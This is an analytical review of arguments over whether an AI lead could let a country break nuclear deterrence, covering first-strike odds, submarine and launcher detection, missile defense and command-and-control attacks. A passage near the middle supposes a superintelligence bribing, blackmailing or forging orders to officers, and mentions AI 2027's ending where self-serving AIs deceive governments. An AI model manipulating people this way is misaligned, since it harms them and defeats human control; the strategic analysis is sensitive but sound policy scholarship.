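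*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* contains a similar complaint about Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs but don't explain exactly how the balance of power would change. The criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner, because he names sensors, drones and interceptors, and one can argue about each of them. His suggestion that new science might disable nuclear weapons remotely is much closer to Calvinball, a game in which players make up the rules as they go.

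Fearon therefore starts from what even a superintelligence could not do. Physical law rules out faster-than-light travel but hardly anything on Aschenbrenner's list. Randomization gives a more useful limit. If a general chooses between several lines of attack by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. The crew of a missile truck could choose hiding places in the same way. The coin flip only keeps the choice secret, though, and the truck still has to stay out of sight once it moves.

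The most important limit on AI for a first strike is missing information. Fearon thinks AI will not be able to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, for much the same reason that it cannot predict next week's lottery numbers. Too many small interactions affect the outcome, and nobody can observe most of them. Giving a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because there are no past cases to check it against. An AI's simulations might be far better than anything a general staff has today, but its owner would find it very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

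Fearon also expects people to need time to reorganize factories and armed forces around new inventions. He admits that all these limits are loose. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon made a preliminary attempt to set out such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which RAND published in 2025. Fearon cites it for the limits imposed by physics and computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it gets larger.

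### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon follows Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, in thinking that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not just because of their explosive power. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still do this.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and North Korea's economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Fearon thinks North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't made an invasion possible or persuaded Kim Jong Un to stop building his own.

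Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skillful side wins, even if it cares less about the outcome. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even some nuclear damage, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Such a contest can still end in disaster, especially over places both sides care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

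Fearon's North Korean example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because nobody invaded the country between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had China as an ally, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. North Korea is better evidence that a small nuclear arsenal can offset a very large one, which is the point relevant to AI.

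Fearon's distinction exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the coalition was fighting a conventional war that better technology could decide. Aschenbrenner's forecast of enormous economic growth has the same gap. A country with ten times its rival's output might still be unable to march on the rival's capital, unless it also used that wealth to develop a way to stop the rival's nuclear missiles.

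The risk a government will accept in a nuclear crisis depends on how much damage it expects to suffer. A government that expects to lose two cities can accept more risk than one that expects to lose fifty. AI could therefore shift the bargaining well before it made anyone invulnerable. Fearon accepts that AI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect, but he thinks the other side would respond by protecting its forces better.

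### The odds of a disarming first strike

An attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers that may be in the air, and weapons in hidden or deeply buried stores. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such an attack, involving sensors, missiles, and the people who operate them. Automation would replace the people with more hardware and software, which can also fail. No country can rehearse the whole attack on a real enemy, so he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

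An attack that is almost certain to destroy any given nuclear target can still fail to destroy all of them. If a country has 300 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). At 99.9 percent per target, it rises to about 74 percent. For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker could fail against each target only about once in 30,000 attempts.

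*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest gain that would justify taking such odds as V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. The last column of the table applies the formula to the illustration, leaving out I.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Gain needed, as a multiple of the damage from retaliation |
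|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 19 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.35 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.03 |

At 99 percent, victory would have to be worth 19 times the loss from retaliation, and hardly anything could be worth that much. Even at 99.9 percent, it would have to be worth about a third as much as the cities that the surviving missiles could hit. This supports Fearon's guess that few leaders would plan such an attack in cold blood. But the formula treats any retaliation as equally damaging, although three surviving missiles would do less damage than 300. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also assumes that the winner of the race to AGI need not fear a second strike at all, which Fearon disputes.

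The example's least realistic assumption is that failures are independent, since they often have a common cause. If the attacker's software mistakes one type of decoy for a launcher, it will probably make that mistake everywhere. For an attacker that is otherwise 99.9 percent accurate, a 10 percent chance of a fault that ruins the whole attack would lower the chance of complete success from 74 percent to 67 percent.

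Failures with a shared cause can also help the attacker. If all misses in the 99 percent case had a single cause, then 99 times in 100 every weapon would hit, and otherwise every weapon would miss. Each target would still face a 99 percent chance of destruction, but the chance that no target survives would be 99 percent instead of 5 percent. Fearon's "thousands of uncertain steps" protect the defender only if the steps can fail independently.

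A weakness shared by all the defender's weapons would be even more dangerous. Suppose all 300 depend on the same software, and a cyberattack has an even chance of permanently disabling them. If it fails, the attacker can still launch the physical strike, which has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon. The chance of eliminating all 300 rises from 5 to about 52 percent. The defender would gain little from another 300 missiles running the same software, but a great deal from a few bombers or submarines that did not use it. The attacker still could not be sure that the cyberattack had a 50 percent chance of working, because testing it could reveal it to the defender.

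Fearon also says little about repeated shots. If failures are independent, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying a target with one weapon has a 99 percent chance with two and a 99.9 percent chance with three. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might supply the extra weapons, but the attacker would still have to know where the targets are, because every weapon aimed at the wrong place will miss.

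### Geist on combining sensor data

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that any computer could reliably supply that knowledge. Fearon says he generally agrees with Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Vice quotes the book's claim that both AI and nuclear weapons elicit "an astonishing degree of magical thinking". Geist's main subject is sensor fusion, which combines radar, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other data into a single account of what is where.

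In his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford gives two reasons why more sensors will not solve the problem. One is that data may be false, for example because an enemy planted a report or a sensor is faulty. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what is reliable, and more data of doubtful quality cannot supply one. If the theory is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, even with a faster computer.

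The other reason is computational complexity. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same data. More data rule out some arrangements, but each new item has to be checked against everything already known, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than computers can improve. Even if a computer could eventually find the answer, an attacker needs it before the launchers move again.

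A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve, and one that is hard in general may be easy in the cases that actually come up. Suppose an analyst wants to match 20 radar contacts with 20 objects in satellite pictures. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them, but a standard method finds the best pairing quickly without trying them all. If the analyst adds a third list, of 20 intercepted radio signals, no known method is fast on every possible version of the problem as the lists grow, but a computer can often still find a good match.

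Lin qualifies the mathematical result in two ways. It applies to the worst cases, which a commander may never meet, and approximate answers often take far less computing. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern exact methods that work on every version of a problem. They also typically assume that P does not equal NP, which nobody has proved. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward. An attacker needs to be better than the people hiding the missiles, even if its solution is far from perfect.

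According to Fearon, Geist thinks theoretical computer science makes it certain that AGI could not solve the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike. The theory cannot support that certainty. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is probably right that shortcuts have limits and that some problems will defeat even a superhuman intelligence, but nobody has shown that finding a particular country's launchers is one of those problems.

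Approximate answers are unusually risky in a disarming strike. An army commander who finds nine-tenths of the enemy's tanks is doing well, but a nuclear attacker who misses 3 launchers out of 300 may lose several cities. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and changing routines, so the attacker can't count on an average case. The attacker could try to avoid the calculation, for instance by destroying the decoys as well, but that would take a great many weapons. Following every submarine from the moment it leaves port would take a great many trackers, none of which could lose its submarine.

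Geist's point about deception seems stronger than his point about complexity, because it doesn't depend on what kind of algorithm the attacker has. AI can also help the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls Geist's "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive ideas. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already argued that misdirection was winning over the all-seeing surveillance American planners had long wanted.

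The failure of an earlier confident forecast also supports Fearon's view. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and armies can still hide their forces. This doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but it is a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes one.

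### Perfect defense and other ways to deliver a bomb

A country could also try to escape retaliation by stopping the missiles after launch. Fearon thinks this would be even harder than a first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way around the earth in orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects the defender has to track. A country that fears AI could take control of its missiles in flight can program them before launch and then cut off contact, although this would be dangerous because nobody could call them back.

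Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests that a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, perhaps with shipments of drugs, or release undersea drones from merchant ships near a port. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

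The comparison with drugs is weaker than it sounds, because a drug smuggler can lose many shipments and still make a profit, while a government caught with one atomic bomb in a foreign city might start the war it was trying to deter. Fearon also suggests hiding weapons in remote orbits, and says Russia might place Poseidon on the seabed. Cold War treaties forbid nuclear weapons in both places. A desperate government might break them, so his argument holds as a claim about what is possible, but it is less reassuring as a description of how countries would keep the peace.

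Fearon also considers the first strike and missile defense mostly one at a time, when an attacker could combine them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that truly effective missile defense would let a country strike first without fearing retaliation from the weapons that survived. In the example with 300 targets, suppose each target holds one missile, the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, and the defense has a 95 percent chance of stopping each survivor. Then the chance that nothing gets through is about 86 percent, compared with 5 percent for the strike alone. The attacker's real odds would be worse, because one surviving submarine could carry many warheads. Still, the combination could succeed even if neither system would be enough alone, and Aschenbrenner's plan combines them. Fearon's best reply is that neither system would stop a bomb already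 in the country.

### The exception for mind control

Fearon explicitly allows one exception, accepting that the nuclear revolution might end if AI could control the minds of selected people and one side got this ability well before the other. He considers this fanciful, and he seems to be right.

But an attacker might need only simpler methods, such as bribery, blackmail and forged orders, which have always worked on some people some of the time. A superintelligence might be much better at all three, and it would need to reach only the officers who could delay a launch. Air gaps offer limited protection because people carry things across them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no connection to the internet. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, suggest that persuasion is never certain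 to work, raises the risk of detection and becomes harder if several people must approve an action. Requiring several approvals helps prevent an unauthorized launch, but it could also make an authorized one easier to block.

In AI 2027's race ending, nuclear deterrence works, but humanity dies anyway because both governments trust AIs that serve themselves. Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems with their own aims, so his chapter responds to the war Aschenbrenner describes but hardly addresses the catastrophe in AI 2027.

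### Temporary advantages in conventional and cyber war

Fearon concedes that an AI lead could matter a good deal in war below the nuclear level. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might also be able to seize or defend territory. If China had far better targeting before the United States did, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon says time lags could matter here because having time to adjust would help the defender.

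These conquests would involve non-nuclear countries, or places that a nuclear power did not consider vital. Fearon calls such territory "marginal", but many governments would regard the loss of Taiwan and its chip factories as a turning point. Aschenbrenner's claim of complete dominance would be false, since the country with the AI lead couldn't defeat the United States at home. But a lead of months might still let it defeat friends of the United States abroad and decide something as important as who controls Taiwan.

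Cyberattacks have less predictable effects. If both sides can break into each other's systems, Fearon thinks neither will trust its own equipment, which might make war slightly less likely. If only one side can break into the other's systems, and can also find every weakness in its own, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether this advantage is realistic.

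Fearon finds a cyberattack on nuclear command and control less alarming because the damage would probably be temporary. But *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, raises the possibility that an outage could last long enough for other weapons to destroy the launchers and submarines. Fearon says some kind of physical attack would have to follow a cyberattack, but he doesn't ask how much easier that attack would be against an enemy that could not give orders for a few hours.

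### Whether countermeasures would come in time

At almost every step, Fearon expects the threatened country to respond by hiding its weapons better, disconnecting a network or finding another way to deliver a bomb. Lin also thinks it absurd to expect a nuclear power to do nothing while it loses its deterrent. When defenses against ballistic missiles appeared, designers put several warheads and decoys on each missile. When radar exposed bombers, crews flew low and jammed it. A country hiding its forces also knows them better than the attacker does, so it can simulate attacks on itself to see which countermeasures work.

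Countries took years to respond to past threats to their nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that their rivals' technology has always advanced slowly enough for them to protect their ability to retaliate, and that AI research on weapons could end this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles. Its construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence, a submarine that took that long to build would be more than a century of progress out of date when it entered service.

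Fearon's argument depends little on when AGI arrives, but it does depend on how fast weapons improve afterwards. He says the speed of a response would depend on political and organizational circumstances, but does not estimate it. Governments could carry out some of his ideas quickly, such as printing random code tables for their forces and enforcing air gaps more strictly, because these require no new inventions. Others would take much longer. For example, he passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. No missile submarine could sail from the ocean to Baikal or Qinghai, so Russia and China would have to build or assemble them on the shore.

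A frightened government also has faster options, such as keeping armed bombers in the air or letting computers make more of the decisions about when to fire. These could restore deterrence within days or weeks, but with a much higher risk of accidental war. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that are confident they can retaliate to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Fearon's case for countermeasures, adds that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, which is hard to dispute. Fearon recognizes the danger and wants governments to make their retaliatory forces more robust.

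It would be safer to prepare before anyone has a superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. A country that already has several kinds of nuclear forces could lose one and still have time to replace it, while a country that depends on one kind, or on one shared computer network, might have to win the race between detection and concealment on the first attempt.

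## Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on finding and destroying nuclear forces

Fearon argues mostly from limits that would apply to any AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* by examining each system an attacker would have to defeat. The text is a reprint of their *Foreign Affairs* magazine article. They added technical detail in an interview released in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Winter-Levy studies national security and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Lalwani is a lawyer who worked at the White House on technology competition with China.

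Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue against Hendrycks and his co-authors, who wrote that advanced AI could give one country complete dominance over its rivals. Aschenbrenner makes the same claim, so most of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's points apply to him too, although they name neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027*. They do not define AGI. For most of the discussion they assume that AI improves quickly but without a sudden leap, which they treat as a separate case.

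Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy every weapon in a disarming first strike, disable the nuclear command and control needed to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

### Submarines

Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help find submarines by combining signals too faint for people to notice. Sonar might pick up a trace of machinery noise, a magnetic sensor might register the steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol between these sensors. AI might also hack the systems a navy uses to track its own submarines.

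Submarines are hard to find because an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Submarines are also getting quieter as shipping makes the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Some sensors would also have to be placed in waters where the other navy could sabotage them.

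A navy can also make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine would gain very little.

Finding a submarine once is also of limited use if the attacker then loses track of it. As an illustration, suppose the attacker knows only that the submarine moves at 10 km/h. After 24 hours, it could be up to 240 km from where it was last detected, anywhere in an area of about 181,000 square kilometers (π × 240²), the size of Cambodia. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one nuclear warhead would sink any submarine within 5 km. It ignores the overlap between explosions, so the real numbers would be higher.

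| Time since last contact | Greatest distance traveled | Area to search | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 km² | 4 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 144 |
| 24 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 2,304 |
| 72 hours | 720 km | 1,630,000 km² | 20,736 |

The area where the submarine could be grows with the square of the time since contact was lost, so an attacker can still strike after an hour but has to start the search again after a day. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. On these assumptions, China would use up all of them on one American submarine it had lost track of for 12 hours.

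Real searchers treat some points in the circle as more likely than others. Finabel (2026), a center for cooperation between European armies, describes how they simulate many possible tracks, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities with every new signal. This can shrink the search considerably. But the new signal has to come from the submarine they are looking for, and Finabel notes that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish submarines carrying nuclear missiles from other submarines.

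An attacker could also do without continuous tracking if it could find each submarine again every hour or so, but it would need to know where all of them were at the same moment. If there were five submarines at sea and the gaps in tracking were independent, an attacker that could locate each one 90 percent of the time would know where all five were about 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, that would rise to 95 percent. These odds are much better than for the hundreds of targets on land, so the small number of submarines would not be much of an obstacle to an attacker that had solved the detection problem.

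Winter-Levy takes his timescale from Stefanick (2025), who concludes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond". One of Stefanick's reasons resembles Geist's point about deceptive data. The other, which seems stronger, is that new sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so they should help a navy guard its own submarines before they help it hunt another country's.

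This matters most for Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in protected waters near their own coasts. A smaller sea is easier to search. After three days the circle in the example would be about as large as the whole Sea of Okhotsk, where some of Russia's submarines probably patrol, and the search area would stop growing. But American forces would have to search it within reach of Russian aircraft, mines and attack submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would want them for many other jobs. American missile submarines sail without escorts and rely mostly on the size of the open ocean for protection. A breakthrough in detecting submarines in the open ocean would therefore hurt the United States most, since it also keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China.

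Other specialists mostly agree with Stefanick. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during a multinational exercise in the Pacific in 2026. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor think the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". Stupples, an engineering professor writing in *Asia Times*, disagrees and thinks submarines will no longer be able to move unseen.

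Forecasts measured in decades don't really rebut Aschenbrenner's argument, though, because they assume research continues at about its usual speed. At the pace he expects from superintelligence, the next 20 years of progress would take less than two. The physics of seawater does count against his argument, because faster research wouldn't change how seawater behaves.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Winter-Levy thinks AI is unusually well suited to searching for them. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of images to train a model on. AI could help without finding a launcher's exact location. In most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher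 might be, and AI could make that area many times smaller.

The launchers hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels, and drive in short bursts at night or under cloud. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis an attacker would have to find them all deep inside enemy territory and destroy them almost simultaneously, within minutes or hours. The defender could hang nets over long stretches of road, build decoy trucks, transmit less, or feed false information into channels that foreign intelligence services monitor. In a conflict it might also shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage, though doing so in peacetime would be very provocative.

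Making the launch trucks faster would also help because, as with a submarine that has had more time to move, the attacker would have to search a larger area. On open ground, doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could reach in a given time. The gain is smaller on a road network, because the attacker only has to watch the roads and whatever is beside them.

Most of these measures are cheap and none needs advanced AI, so a country that has fallen behind could still use them. This is probably Winter-Levy and Lalwani's most useful point against the idea that a lead in AI would directly allow a country to disarm its rival. The point is less reassuring about how the launchers operate on an ordinary day, and a later argument against the two authors builds on this weakness.

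### Missile defense

Lalwani says a missile defense has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict where each will go, and hit it, all in less than 30 minutes. She thinks American defenses could probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do far worse against a large salvo. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's.

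He also warns against judging by Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets fired from nearby. Aschenbrenner's example, the missiles Iran fired at Israel, is somewhat better because they came from much farther away. But those missiles carried conventional explosives. A defense that stopped 99 percent of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through, enough to destroy three cities.

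AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, predict flight paths, and design lighter, cheaper interceptors. But a model needs good data about decoys to recognize them, and rivals have strong reasons to hide that data. Winter-Levy suggests they could even stage missile tests to produce misleading data for the model. Attackers can also fire from unexpected directions or target the defense system itself. He and Lalwani stress that such systems take years to build, and that a rival would be preparing its response in the meantime. Like Fearon, they add that a country facing a perfect missile defense could still smuggle in a bomb or send one by sea.

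### Nuclear command and control

An attacker could try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American command and control system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts on land or in the air, and to attack early-warning satellites. Some other parts depend little on concealment. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 meters down in solid rock, which might survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

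Winter-Levy worries more about cyberattacks. He thinks AI might find ways to blind warning systems or block orders, and that some of the weaknesses it would exploit probably exist already. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the danger to grow as governments replace old analog equipment with digital systems. But an attacker would need to stay inside the network for a long time without being noticed, and anyone who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear war. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target, as Fearon pointed out. Governments can use several networks with different software, and they will have their own AI looking for intruders.

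Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy describes the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as one that would retaliate automatically. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that it instead passed authority to officers in a bunker, who then decided whether to retaliate. He cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners had considered full automation and rejected it because of the risk of accidental war. If Pimpale is right, an attacker could also have tried to delay or deceive these officers, but would have had to reach them in time.

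### Concessions about speed and partial success

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold, but they have several reservations. The largest is about an intelligence explosion that takes only weeks or months, which Lalwani said in the interview "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Winter-Levy thinks the laws of physics would still apply and armed forces would still need time to test the new systems and change their plans, but he doesn't claim to know how much.

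He also thinks a rival might not see some breakthroughs coming. Others would notice if a country filled the sea with sensors or built thousands of interceptors. But they might not notice if its AI became much better at reading the pictures and signals it already collects, and then they would have no reason to take precautions.

Submarine fleets have been temporarily vulnerable before. For parts of the 1960s through the 1980s, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Winter-Levy points out that even then the United States couldn't have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal, because it would also have had to deal with the missiles on land.

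Another reservation is about what counts as success. Many academics hold that stopping nine-tenths of Russia's weapons would hardly matter if the other tenth got through. American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. On that view, even imperfect AI would be useful in a crisis. Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't settle this question, which Winter-Levy calls political rather than technical. Leaving it open weakens their case more than they admit, because much of it rests on the attacker needing near-certainty before it acts.

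They reply partly by asking what a president would do with a system that supposedly located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Lalwani doubts that anyone would trust it enough to launch. Winter-Levy adds that the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s. But a government could benefit greatly from such a system without attacking anyone, if its rival believed the system worked and gave way in a crisis over Taiwan.

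### Goldstein and Salib on Aschenbrenner's drones

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not discuss Aschenbrenner's idea that millions of tiny drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, address it by name in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Lawfare, 2025). They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so their AGI could arrive well before anything Aschenbrenner would call superintelligence.

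They conclude that he could be right but that it's far from obvious. They doubt it mainly because nuclear weapons are old, simple machines. The first bombs contained no computers, and the missiles that carry them could run on 1950s technology. The weapons aren't connected to a network an AI could break into, they are spread across land, sea and air, and their locations are closely guarded secrets. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to hack. Physics limits what sensors can detect through churning water, but they also warn that people who write about AI most often err by underestimating it.

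These are mostly reasons why the weapons would be hard to find or hack. They don't cover what a drone could do once it reached a silo or a truck, and simple machinery may be just as easy to break as complicated machinery. Aschenbrenner's drones would still have to cross a continent or find a submarine at sea on the power a mouse-sized machine can carry, and he doesn't explain how. The Lawfare article does little to support or refute his claim, which nobody has examined closely.

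Goldstein and Salib are more specific about how frightened governments might respond. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. A country that feared its leader would be assassinated by drone might give that power to more people. It might also build a dead-hand system, which launches unless it regularly receives a coded message. Cutting the country's communications would then trigger the launch the attacker wanted to prevent, which would remove much of the reason for attacking command and control, but a broken cable could also trigger a launch. A weak country might hide a large stockpile at home and threaten to detonate it there, relying on nuclear winter to punish everyone. No missile defense could stop that. The threat might be believable from a government about to be destroyed, but it would be useless in a dispute over an island.

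If deterrence survives, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the country with AGI to win proxy wars more easily. It could then dominate much of the world without ever invading a nuclear power. Fearon makes a similar concession about conventional war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's joint article in *Foreign Affairs* gives this possibility less attention than it deserves.

### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale gives the most detailed reply. He is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He has a computer science degree and has worked on testing AI models and on a startup that built training environments for them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, he says that deterrence has lasted because an attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time, and each has been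 too expensive so far. He thinks AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s, without new physics, robots or superintelligence. The article doesn't mention AI 2027 or Situational Awareness.

| Requirement | How Pimpale thinks a country with an AI lead could meet it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands) | Submarine missiles on low flight paths, covering 2,000 km in 10 minutes; software flaws found by AI that delay or confuse the warning | Knowing beforehand that the delay will be long enough |
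| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to detect them, underwater drones to follow them | Satellites give only brief detections, and drones lack range |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Tunnels, nets and decoys |
| Destroy all silos | Faster and more accurate missiles | Silo missiles can launch sooner than any others |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Cost, and bombs that don't arrive by missile |
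| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Small, precise warheads, with tens of thousands of deaths instead of millions | Leaders might still refuse |

Pimpale's best point against Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that a surprise attack in peacetime would catch nearly all the weapons in known places. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most navies keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. The attacker would have to find a handful of submarines and hit everything else before the defender could react. Pimpale cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who in 2006 modeled a surprise American attack on Russia using 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points. They expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be destroyed.

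This shows that the countermeasures Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe work only if the defender has already taken them. Nets over the road don't protect a launcher parked in its garrison. But the defender could fix this fairly easily by keeping some launchers out at all times, although this would mean more wear, more accidents and a more nervous rival. Pimpale agrees that a higher state of alert would make the attack much harder.

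His plan for finding submarines is weaker. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and laser satellites might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. He acknowledges that both would reveal positions only temporarily, and that drones would have to do the tracking. Sanchez looked at space-based sensors and found no real improvement in detection. A drone following the submarine in the earlier example would have to travel 240 km a day, or 7,200 km in a month, without losing contact or being detected.

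Current drones are a long way from that. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the US Navy's Orca, a very large underwater drone built by Boeing, is around five years late. Jones, the Brookings scholar, told O'Connor that the United States has no major operational program for large underwater drones, and that crossing an ocean takes a lot of space, energy and computing power. He also said this could change quickly. AI might well let drones steer without an operator, but it would help less with supplying the energy they need to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine.

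### The estimate of two to five years

In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could develop the ability to carry out such a strike in two to five years. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, with AI that can do most programming and routine office work. That AI may come sooner, given how quickly OpenAI's agents improved during 2026. If it does, the two to five years could start sooner, but they wouldn't by that fact alone be shorter, because most of the time would go into building things.

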